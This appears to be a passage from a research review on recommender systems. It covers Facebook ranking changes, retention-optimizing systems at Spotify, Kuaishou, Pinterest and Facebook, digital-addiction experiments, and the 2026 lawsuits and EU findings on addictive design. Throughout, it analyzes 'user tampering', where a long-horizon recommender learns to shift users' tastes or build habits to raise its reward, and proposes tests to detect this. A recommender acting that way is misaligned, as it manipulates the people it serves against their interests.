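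The 78% drop looks somewhat larger because it starts from a peak of about 2,400 reactions around the 2020 election. The fall to 520 is about two-thirds when compared with the roughly 1,550 reactions a typical post got between spring 2018 and spring 2020.

The 2018 change had a much smaller effect on these pages. Reactions per post fell from about 1,960 to 1,550, which Talaga and colleagues don't report as a statistically significant drop. Fraxanet and colleagues found that engagement rose from early 2018, but their dataset includes links that friends shared, whereas Talaga and colleagues counted reactions to publishers' own posts. The two results could both be correct, since the MSI change favored friends' posts over pages.

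Reactions rose again from about 630 to 1,190 around December 2024, shortly before Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending the policy. The quick recovery suggests that years of seeing less news did not cause a lasting loss of interest in it. But the recovery may partly reflect interest in Donald Trump's return to office, and the data end five weeks after the announcement. The increase also occurred only at low- and medium-quality outlets.

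### How to tell adaptation from a learned policy

A party that posts more attacks because attacks get shared is responding to the recommender's objective, which its staff learn about by watching which posts succeed. In user tampering, the recommender itself learns to change users. Both can leave users with angrier feeds, but only tampering depends on rewarding the recommender for changing users. Facebook's formula scored only the predicted response to each post, and it still gave parties a reason to attack each other.

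*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) comes closest to separating these steps in real data. Newspapers often use different headlines for the same article on Facebook and in print, so the print headline gives some idea of what editors would have written without Facebook. Shen compared the two in the three weeks before and after July 19, 2022, when Facebook announced that it was reducing political content.

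| Step | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Views per post | about 100,000 | about 73,000 |
| Users' response | Likes, comments and shares per view | 0.34% | 0.33% (no significant change) |
| Supply | Gap in slant between post and print, per point of print slant | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Newspapers posted about as often as before, but their posts became more like the print headlines. The posts' emotional tone relative to print didn't change. Users responded to what they saw at about the same rate as before, so a sudden change in their tastes is an unlikely explanation.

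Editors seem to have responded to Facebook's announcement by no longer rewriting headlines for the platform, but this doesn't mean that newspapers became more neutral. After the announcement, posts about stories with slanted print headlines became more slanted relative to other posts. Shen measures slant by counting phrases that one party uses more than the other in Congress. For example, a New York Times post that said "Affordable Care Act" scored as strongly left-leaning, while the print headline said "Care Act" and scored zero. Shen also estimates that changing the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that outlets add online, but that figure depends on a detailed model of how users, Facebook and publishers make decisions.

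Creators can also adapt for the better. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) studied German newspapers after Facebook updated its feed in 2013 and 2014 to favor quality news, again using print editions for comparison. They report that the political viewpoints within each outlet's posts became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation.

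A platform could also look for tampering by keeping a small random group of users on the old ranking after everyone else gets the new one. Creators would write mainly for the majority, but both groups would see their posts. The two explanations would then imply different results.

| What to measure | If creators adapted | If the recommender learned to change users |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds of users on the old ranking | Become angrier too | Stay about the same |
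| Responses to a fixed set of old posts | Similar in both groups | Different between the groups |
| Who gets provoking posts | People likely to respond now | People likely to respond more later, even if they ignore the posts now |

A shortsighted ranking could also accidentally change how people respond to the old posts, but its objective would not favor showing people provoking posts that they ignore. Angrier posts may also eventually change users' tastes, whoever is responsible for the posts. Platforms should therefore compare the two groups on the same date, when creators have adapted equally for both, instead of comparing users in 2019 with users in 2017.

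## Systems that optimize for return visits over days and weeks

Some companies have tried to optimize retention, meaning whether users come back on later days or weeks. Spotify has done this for podcasts, Facebook for notifications, and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, for several of its products. By comparison, Facebook's 2018 formula scored immediate responses, and YouTube's REINFORCE recommender added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. If changing someone's tastes takes three weeks, the retention systems are the most likely to earn more reward by doing it.

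### Why return visits are hard to learn from

When someone returns to an app, it is hard to tell which recommendations contributed, because they may have seen hundreds over the previous few days. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, calculated how much harder this makes learning. In their example, Spotify wants to know which of two items suits a group of listeners better. It could compare how long people listen to each item straight away, or compare everything they listen to for as long as they use Spotify. The better item adds only immediate listening, so both methods would give the right answer with enough data. But the lifetime total also includes the random variation in people's responses to every other recommendation. With 30 recommendations a day for 60 days, the lifetime comparison needs about 1,800 times as many users to work well,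 more than 50 million instead of about 30,000.

Return visits also depend on things the recommender doesn't control. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the next-day return rate on one short-video platform ranged from about 70% in one week to about 81% in another. Such platforms often celebrate improvements of only hundredths of a percent. An A/B test removes most of this weekly variation, but the training data still contain it.

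Users also adapt slowly. Suppose three months of clickbait would cut someone's visits by a tenth, and she sees 50 items a day. Each of the 4,500 items would then reduce her visits by about 0.002%, which is far too little for a system to detect one item at a time. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Boutilier and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this problem and proposes grouping decisions, so that the system commits to one kind of recommendation for a while. If it chose between clickbait and no clickbait once a week, each choice would affect her visits about 350 times as much.

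Slow tampering is hard for a recommender to learn for the same reason. But an A/B test keeps each group of users on one policy for the whole test, so a company that runs tests for months may select policies that slowly change users in ways its recommender could not have learned.

In a talk at QCon San Francisco (2024), Saurabh Gupta and Gaurav Chakravorty recommended that engineers try several reward horizons. A longer horizon is closer to what the company wants, but makes it harder to tell whether the recommendation caused the result. Gupta and Chakravorty reported that rewards at several horizons had raised daily users and sessions, but the talk's abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the platform.

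### Spotify's podcast recommender

Maystre and colleagues begin by modeling a person's whole relationship with Spotify. Each day she gets many recommendations from different parts of the app. Her response depends on her tastes, her history with the service, her circumstances and chance. At the end of each day she leaves for good with probability 1 − γ, which on average has the same effect as discounting her later listening by a factor of γ per day.

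The team then looked at a single position, such as the banner on the home screen, without changing the rest of the app. It asked how much each podcast would add to the user's lifetime total if it appeared there. Estimating this directly would run into the problem of the 1,800 responses, so the team assumed that the total is a sum over individual shows and that recommending a show affects only how much the user listens to that show. It also assumed that today's recommendation affects her later listening only through her recorded history with the show, such as whether she has now tried it. This last assumption allows Spotify to learn from everyone who discovers a show, however they found it.

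Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations probably do have wider effects. A new podcast may replace an old one, and a bad suggestion may make someone close the app. With the assumptions in place, though, the value of recommending an unfamiliar show is simple:

score = chance she tries it × (1 + days she is expected to return to it in the next 59)

Suppose a celebrity interview show has a 10% chance of being tried and an average of two return days, while a history series has a 6% chance and nine return days. The interview show scores 0.3 and the history series 0.6. Spotify predicts the return days from the tastes of people who discovered each show more than 60 days earlier.

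For familiar shows, the score counts only what the recommendation adds:

(chance of listening today if recommended − chance if not) × (expected days of listening if she listens today − expected days if she doesn't)

A show that a listener already plays every morning scores close to zero, because she would return to it anyway. Spotify had tested this version only on past data.

Without the return days, the formula for new shows reduces to the chance that the user tries the show, which is what Spotify's existing system maximized. The existing system in effect counted one day of listening and the new one counted 60, so comparing them comes unusually close to testing the effect of the time horizon alone.

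In Spotify's first test, each user saw one recommendation on the home banner, and the team tracked their listening for 60 days. The two systems chose different shows for 63% of users. Among these users, the long-term system led to fewer first listens than the existing one, but people spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show and listened to it on 32% more days. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners weren't responsible for the gain.

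The second test ran for nine weeks and changed a whole row of recommendations, chosen from tens of thousands of eligible podcasts. By the eighth week, users with the long-term system were spending 1.7% more minutes listening to podcasts overall. The number who had found at least one podcast they kept listening to was 5.4% higher. The gain took many weeks to build, so a short test would have understated it.

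These tests are grade 2 evidence, and the first shows the early sacrifice that theory associates with tampering. A simpler explanation is that Spotify recommended shows that fewer people wanted to try but more people wanted to keep listening to. An early sacrifice is weak evidence of manipulation unless researchers also check whether users changed.

Spotify's system credits each recommendation only with listening to the same show, so it can't get credit for using one podcast to make people receptive to another. It could still favor a podcast that changes its own listeners. If a conspiracy show turned a fifth of the people who tried it into daily listeners, they alone would add about 12 return days to its average, and it would outscore the history series. Both tests measured only listening, which can't distinguish a show people are glad they found from one that drew them into beliefs they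 would have rejected beforehand.

### Kuaishou's time between visits

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that Kuaishou trained to bring people back sooner. Each time the app requests videos, the system sets eight weights on predicted responses such as watch time, likes and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. Facebook's engineers, by contrast, had chosen such weights by hand for meaningful social interactions.

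When the user leaves the app and later reopens it, the system learns how long the gap was. It tries to minimize

gap after this session + γ × gap after the next session + γ² × gap after the one after that + …

Kuaishou set γ to 0.95, so the effective horizon is about 20 sessions. That is four days for someone who opens the app five times a day and 40 days for someone who opens it every other day. In the toy case with the provoking posts, changing the user was worthwhile when γᵏ was above ½, which at γ = 0.95 means the change has to happen within 13 sessions. That is under three days for the heavy user and almost four weeks for the occasional one. If Kuaishou's reward behaves similarly, the incentive to change users slowly is strongest for those who use the app least.

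The eight weights limit what the system can do. It can show someone more of the videos that people tend to comment on, but it has no weight for topics such as betting tips or angry politics, so it could move someone toward a topic only if videos on that topic drew a distinctive mix of responses.

Cai and colleagues also changed the reward to reduce noise. They divided each gap between visits by a prediction of its length and capped the result at 3. If the predicted gap is 8 hours, returning after 4 hours counts as 0.5, and staying away for a day or a month counts as 3. Preventing a month's absence therefore improves the reward no more than preventing a day's, while getting frequent visitors to return even sooner still improves it. Cai and colleagues trained separate policies for more and less active users. They also added watch time and interactions to the objective because return visits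 alone gave the system too little to learn from.

In a simulation built from Kuaishou data, Cai and colleagues compared a basic version of the system at γ = 0 and γ = 0.9. Even the γ = 0 version isn't myopic, since it counts the gap after the current session. Raising γ cut the average time to return from 2.001 days to 1.961, about an hour, and raised next-day retention from 59.6% to 60.1%. They write that a γ of 0.95 "outperforms other values in our system", which suggests that Kuaishou had tried several horizons. They don't publish those comparisons, which would be more useful for judging the theory than the test they report.

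That test randomly split live users between the new system and an automated search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, people with the new system were opening the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher, so for every 10,000 people who would have come back anyway, about five more did. The test changed the learning method along with the objective, so it can't isolate the effect of the horizon.

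The gains grew slowly until day 80, then sharply until day 100, with no early loss on average. The late rise could mean that users took months to adapt, though Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to continued training. Kuaishou could have tested this by moving some users to the trained system on day 100. If those users had immediately matched the people who had used it from the start, slow adaptation would be an unlikely explanation.

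### Kuaishou's later systems

Xue and colleagues, several of whom worked at Kuaishou, built a successor to Cai and colleagues' system that was designed to cope with changing user behavior. They tested it against the earlier system for two weeks on a platform with about 25 million daily active users. Average retention over seven days rose by 0.014%, comments rose by 0.8%, and people marked fewer videos as disliked. Both systems optimized return visits, so the test shows that better learning helped but doesn't show the effect of a longer horizon.

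In search, people who return soon may be satisfied or may have failed to find what they wanted. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in Kuaishou's video search by giving a search no satisfaction reward if the user reworded it. Otherwise, half of that reward depends on how soon the user searches again compared with their usual habits, and half on whether they search the next day. Withholding the reward for reworded searches guards against the problem Microsoft found in an experiment with Bing, where worse results made people search more.

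Zhou and colleagues compared this with a reinforcement learning system optimized for engagement, using 10% of search traffic for two months. With the longer-term reward, people reworded 0.32% fewer searches and watched for 0.61% longer, and their retention kept rising relative to the other group's. Search therefore seems to have become a little more useful, but the reward still counts quick returns as satisfaction, even if they come from restlessness.

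The largest effect came from live streams, where viewers can buy gifts for the people they watch. From July to October 2024, Kuaishou tested a system that credited recommendations with the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a streamer. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that revenue rose by 38.64% in a test group of more than 20 million users. On the ordinary video feed, the same approach raised weekly retention by only 0.021%. More spending could mean that viewers found streamers they wanted to support, or that the system learned which viewers could be led to overspend. Kuaishou could have checked by asking viewers a few months later whether they were happy with what they had spent.

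Kuaishou also judges new systems by seven-day retention, which is a form of long-run selection. In a test on 10% of users, *ConAlign* (2026) raised daily users by 0.069% and also increased the diversity of people's interests, measured partly by how many categories each person responded to well over a week. So keeping people on the app didn't require narrowing what they watched, at least in this test. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that likes, comments and similar responses rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, but views of new videos without an established audience fell by 44.7% on the main app.

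### Substitutes for retention at Pinterest and Netflix

Pinterest, where people collect images for projects such as recipes and home decorating, has mostly avoided training on return visits directly. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) calls reinforcement learning for events days away "highly challenging" and instead describes a system that ranks items by the predicted chance that someone will save and revisit them.

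Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, looked for other behaviors that could stand in for retention. They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% then used it on at least three days in each of the next two. People who saved images or followed chains of related ones ("rabbit holes" in the paper) were more likely to increase their use this way. People who briefly looked at many topics were less likely to, once the researchers accounted for how much each person had seen. But these are correlations, and someone who is about to redecorate a kitchen may save more images and return more often whatever Pinterest recommends.

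The team added rewards for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. They tested this on three parts of Pinterest against ranking by predicted immediate engagement alone. Sessions with a meaningful action, such as saving or searching, became 0.15% more common when the change applied to related images and 0.14% more common when it applied to notifications. This is another grade 2 comparison, but the rewards cover less than a day, so the system isn't directly rewarded for changes that take weeks.

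Another reward penalized images that people opened and left almost at once. Pinterest first set the threshold at one second for everyone. The overall figures on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. Pinterest then lowered the threshold to half a second for those users, and over a month results improved for both less active and more active users. Time spent rose by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer images.

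Pinterest also openly rewards one kind of preference shift. It doubled the training weight of images that users engaged with but that resembled none of their existing interests. The share of weekly users who used Pinterest for two or more purposes then rose by 0.18%. Many people would presumably welcome a new hobby, but Wang and colleagues report no survey asking users whether they did.

Wang and colleagues report that Netflix has also designed a proxy reward for long-term satisfaction. Netflix uses this reward in a contextual bandit, so the horizon extends only as far as the outcomes that Netflix builds into the reward.

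### Facebook's notifications

Facebook's reinforcement learning platform is called Horizon, although the name has nothing to do with the horizon of a reward. One of its uses was to decide whether to send someone a push notification. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that Facebook had previously relied on predictions such as the chance of a click. This can favor people who would have visited anyway. The new system estimates the user's later activity both ways and compares them:

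value of notifying = expected reward if Facebook sends it − expected reward if it doesn't

Suppose a frequent visitor's expected reward is 50.1 with the notification and 50 without, while an occasional visitor's is 6 with it and 5 without. The frequent visitor may be more likely to click, but notifying the occasional visitor adds ten times as much expected reward.

The reward was activity on Facebook minus a penalty for each notification. The engineers also adjusted the cutoff to keep the new system's decisions broadly in line with the old system's. The change therefore affected which notifications people got more than how many they got.

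In an A/B test, the new system at first performed about as well as the old one, then did better as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report "a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions" but give no figures. Facebook built a similar system for people who run pages, using several weeks of their behavior. It raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of use without reducing the quality of notifications, which earlier models had failed to do. Neither account reports whether people were glad they visited more often.

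### What the tests compared and measured

| System | Horizon | Comparison | Reported result | Measured beyond use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts | 60 days | Ranking by chance of a first listen | 81% more minutes with the recommended show; 1.7% more podcast listening in week 8 | Nothing |
| Kuaishou, 2023 | About 20 sessions | Automated search for weights | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% | Nothing |
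| Xue and colleagues' successor | Later return visits; γ unpublished | Kuaishou's 2023 system | Seven-day retention +0.014% | Dislikes |
| Kuaishou search | One day | Reinforcement learning on engagement | Watch time +0.61%, retention up | Reworded searches |
| Kuaishou live streams | "Lifelong"; γ unpublished | Users without the new system | Revenue +38.64% | Spending |
| *ConAlign* | Retention used to judge the system | Users without the new system | Daily users +0.069% | Diversity of interests |
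| *OneRec-V2* | Retention used to judge the system | Users without the new system | Responses up 9.6% to 29.2% | Views of new videos |
| Pinterest | Rest of the session or day | Ranking by immediate engagement | Meaningful sessions +0.14% to +0.15% | Hides, reports and new interests in related tests |
| Facebook notifications | Several weeks for page managers; otherwise unpublished | Predicted clicks and interactions | Activity up, no figures | Quality of notifications |
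| Platform in the QCon talk | Several, unpublished | Unpublished | Daily users and sessions up | Nothing reported |

Even the measures in the last column come from behavior inside the app. None of the tests included questions about people's tastes, beliefs or regrets, so the results can't show whether a longer horizon changed people in ways they would reject.

The platforms have more than enough users to measure whether these systems shift people's preferences. If Kuaishou surveyed 100,000 people in each arm (half a percent of the group in its live-stream test), it could reliably detect a shift of about 0.013 standard deviations. Spotify could run the same kind of survey on its podcast recommender, where the two versions differ in little besides the optimization horizon.

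### When looking further ahead makes a product less aggressive

A longer horizon can also reveal that a profitable practice is driving people away. The best-known example is *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), in which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied how people learn to ignore the ads in Google's search results. They gave groups of users different ads for a long period, then showed everyone the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from the users. People who had seen worse ads had become less likely to click on good ones. Google used the results to give ad quality more weight, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

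Facebook found a similar delayed harm from clickbait. It gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, and the rules against clickbait and ad-filled websites mattered most. After a month, this group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it.

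A company that had judged either change after three or four weeks would have kept the clickbait. These are the clearest real cases of the theory's prediction that longer horizons favor clickbait less, although in both cases people made the decision by comparing versions, and no recommender learned to avoid clickbait on its own. Netflix's comparison of shorter and longer tests suggested that such reversals may be rare.

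Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with outside researchers and people from seven large platforms. Participants generally believed that many measures of quality increase long-term retention when platforms add them to a ranking formula. They also thought that responses requiring more effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, better predict whether someone will return. This fits Pinterest's finding about saves. But there was no agreed method for finding the weights that maximize retention. Experiments would have to be large and long, and in historical data it is hard to separate the effect of a post from differences between the people who saw it.

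Retention doesn't always favor a calmer product. Several platforms have kept some users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time there and came back less. In Twitter's long-running experiment, users on the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The platforms' ordinary feeds also included quality rules, so predicting engagement may not explain the whole gap. Still, a recommender trained on return visits would probably keep most of what engagement ranking does.

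Surveys might not settle the matter quickly either. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can change how often people say they have experiences such as harassment, but rarely affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launch. They often keep a comparison group without the new features for 6 to 12 months, and surveying that group would allow much more time for a slow change in preferences to appear.

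## Evidence on habit and compulsive use

People may return to an app more often because they like what it recommends, or because opening it has become a habit. A habit increases use on later days, so a recommender with a long horizon could be rewarded for forming one, while a myopic recommender could not. Forming a habit doesn't require changing anyone's opinions or interests. A football fan might still watch only football but check the app twice as often as he would like.

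### How economists separate habit from enjoyment

Suppose a woman watches an hour of cooking videos every evening, and researchers pay her to stop for three weeks. If she watches purely for enjoyment, she should go back to an hour as soon as the payments end. If habit plays a part, she should watch less than an hour at first, because the break has weakened the habit. Neither result would show whether she watches more than she wants to, but the researchers could test that by asking her on Monday how long she would like to watch on Friday. If she says half an hour, then watches for an hour, and would welcome a lock on the app, she has what economists call a self-control problem.

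Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, defined addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and ran an experiment to measure both. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed software that recorded every five seconds which app was on their phone's screen. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up an average of 153 minutes a day.

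A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn money by using these apps less. For three weeks, each hour they cut from their daily average earned them $50, or about $2.50 per hour of use given up. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance. The table compares their use with that of participants who weren't offered the money.

| Period | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | −5 minutes |
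| Three weeks with the payments | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

About a third of the reduction remained in the first three weeks after the payments ended, which is consistent with habit formation. Participants had predicted that some of the reduction would last. Someone who expects a habit to make cutting back harder should start early, but participants barely did. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about their habits but mostly ignore them when deciding how much to use their phones.

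The researchers also let a random 60% of participants set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override one immediately. Nobody was paid to set limits, yet 78% of this group still had limits below their usual use in the last weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. People's willingness to set limits is good evidence of self-control problems, since people happy with their use would have had little reason to restrict it.

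### Where the 31% figure comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps. The figure comes from a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit:

habit next period = 0.30 × (habit now + use now)

Each period lasts three weeks, and each unit of habit adds 1.15 units of use. An extra minute a day in one period therefore adds 0.30 × 1.15, or about 0.34 minutes a day, in the next. If the extra minute continues indefinitely, the habit it builds adds 0.49 minutes a day. That half minute strengthens the habit further, and the total comes to

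1 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 1.96 minutes

In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers treat this as the amount that temptation adds before habit increases it further. Multiplying by 1.96 to account for habit gives 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. So the 31% is an extrapolation, unlike the measured 22 minutes. Most of the alternative versions of the model they tried gave higher figures. But participants weren't representative of Americans, and the study took place early in the pandemic, when most of them were using their phones more.

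Individuals also differ widely from this average. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If a recommender did learn to exploit habit, it would presumably gain most from the second group.

The same estimates give a rough idea of how long a recommender's horizon would have to be to capture the effect of habit. Each extra minute of use leads to about one more minute later, with only about a third of that coming in the next three weeks and about three-quarters within nine weeks. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, which added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, would have received almost no credit for it, while a 60-day horizon like Spotify's would cover most of it. This assumes that habits build as quickly as they fade. The three-week periods are also too long to show any habit that forms within a few days, which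 a shorter horizon could reward.

A myopic recommender can also form habits by accident, so evidence that an app is habit-forming doesn't show that its recommender learned to create habits. The experiment also can't show how much ranking contributed, because the software recorded which app was open but not what it displayed.

### A lasting effect without a habit

An apparent user habit may instead reflect a change in the recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform meant to get people to go to bed. The platform randomly chose a group of users and, between 1 and 5 a.m., raised their ranking scores for videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several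 weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the recommender learned. It had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The campaign put such videos in their feeds, they responded, and the recommender kept showing them related videos afterwards. This explanation fits the platform's logs, in which the mix of content people saw changed after the campaign.

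Some users may also have got into the habit of watching at 2 a.m. The platform could have tested this by keeping the campaign week's data out of the recommender's training for half the group. If that half also kept watching more, habit would be a better explanation. As it stands, this is grade 3 evidence that a change in ranking can have effects that last for weeks.

The same ambiguity affects the payments experiment. Someone who uses Instagram less for three weeks gives its recommender fewer recent clicks to learn from, so her feed may be worse afterwards. This could explain part of the 19-minute reduction after the payments ended. If so, the reduction should be smaller for web browsers, which have no single feed. But Allcott and colleagues broke down the effect by app only for the weeks when people were being paid.

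### Ranking, autoplay, endless scroll and notifications

Autoplay starts the next video without any action from the viewer, infinite scroll keeps adding posts to the page, and push notifications prompt people to open the app. All three could increase use even if a feed were chronological. They can also strengthen the effect of ranking on use.

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic ranking | 40 | 50 |
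| Long-horizon ranking | 44 | 62 |

The longer horizon adds 4 minutes without autoplay and 12 minutes with it. Someone who compared only the first product with the last would find a difference of 22 minutes but could not divide it between the longer horizon and autoplay. A platform can avoid this by randomizing each feature separately. Notifications are harder to classify, because a recommender may decide which ones to send, as Facebook's reinforcement learning system did.

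Twitter tested some of these features separately. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) analyzes experiments on personalized push notifications, personalized emails and the algorithmic timeline, using minutes spent as the outcome. The timeline analysis includes only people who visited at least once during the period and stuck to one type of timeline, so it leaves out anyone who stopped visiting altogether. This is a serious limitation for studying habit. Minutes spent also can't be used to distinguish habit from enjoyment.

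A better test would combine this design with Allcott and colleagues' time limits. A platform could randomly assign people a personalized or chronological feed, then offer everyone the same limits. People would probably use the personalized feed more. If they also chose to restrict it more, that would suggest that ranking adds use they don't want. Randomly varying how far ahead the ranking system optimizes would test the theory directly.

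### The American trials

Several American court cases in 2026 concerned whether social media companies had made their products addictive. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and YouTube, and had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury awarded $6 million, according to Scientific American (2026). A Brookings policy brief (2026) describes the verdict more strongly, as a finding that the companies deliberately designed addictive platforms. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June. Both companies have appealed.

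The verdict is weak evidence about recommenders. Autoplay and infinite scroll are interface features, and a jury decides whether a company is liable to a particular person, not how much of overall use is due to ranking, let alone to optimizing ranking over a longer horizon.

A federal trial in Oakland might have revealed more, but it ended in its second week when Meta settled with dozens of states for $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The trial was due to last six weeks and would probably have included testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). In a separate case in New Mexico, a jury found thousands of violations, carrying a penalty of $375 million. The judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users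 under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

Most of the settlement's terms concern when and how long teenagers use the apps. Meta says it will limit under-18s to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, and that they will need a parent's permission to turn the limit off. The California Attorney General also lists a default block on use from midnight to 6 a.m. and default blocks on notifications overnight and during school hours. The daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, and Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to do so.

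The settlement also lets teenagers choose a feed without personalization, which is its main term on ranking. As with the opt-out feeds that EU law requires, the teenagers who choose it may differ from those who don't. Jennifer King, a Stanford privacy researcher, says in Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, among other features.

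Florida stayed out of the settlement, so researchers could compare teenagers there with those in participating states before and after the new rules begin. This would help show whether time limits and night blocks reduce teenagers' overall use or shift it to other apps. But those limits take effect alongside several other rules, and the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of ranking.

### The European Commission's findings

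The European Commission has gone further toward regulating ranking itself. Its first finding, in February 2026, covered TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system" together. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it.

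Kuaishou reported more frequent app opens as a success for its retention system. Offering users time limits would help show whether they regret the extra visits.

In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Both findings cover ranking and interface features together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

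In November the Commission issued a finding about TikTok's recommender alone. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials distinguished it from cases about notifications or endless scrolling. They objected that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

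One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Tests without that access may be enough to show that a feed repeats harmful content, but not that the system learned to repeat it because repetition forms habits, since a myopic recommender could produce the same feed.

The Commission used internal documents from both companies, but its public summaries don't include the companies' targets for time spent or return visits. YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 was public, but a company-wide target is evidence about the outer loop, not about any one recommender's horizon.

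According to an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes, the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his case what the changes would have done for him. But if TikTok assigned the group at random, it could compare millions of people with and without the safeguard, including how often they returned and how much they watched at night.

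The Commission's findings are preliminary, and the companies can challenge them before it decides on any fine. TikTok said it would contest the February finding (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and called the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the finding against Meta "contestable" and describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

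The table shows which of this evidence concerns ranking.

| Evidence | What researchers varied, or what the case concerned | Separates ranking from other features? |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Payments and time limits | No |
| Luo and colleagues | A temporary ranking boost | Yes |
| Twitter's experiments | The timeline and notifications, separately | Yes |
| Los Angeles verdict | Features such as infinite scroll and autoplay | No |
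| Meta's settlement | Mostly time limits and notifications | No |
| Commission, February and July | Interface features and recommenders together | No |
| Commission, November | TikTok's recommender | Yes, but without a randomized comparison |

In none of these cases did anyone compare a longer horizon with a shorter one.

### Whether heavy use is addiction

Part of the dispute over addiction is about definitions. Allcott and colleagues' definition requires only a habit and a self-control problem, which they call central to addiction to cigarettes, drugs and alcohol. It doesn't require withdrawal symptoms or serious damage to someone's life. By this definition, many people are somewhat addicted to their phones, though a doctor might reasonably require more than this before making a diagnosis. The World Health Organization listed gaming disorder as a medical condition in 2018, but that diagnosis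 doesn't cover social media feeds.

In the experiment's first survey, participants gave mixed accounts of their phone use. Forty-one percent said they often or always had at least one of the more severe signs of addiction, such as withdrawal or relapse. But 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

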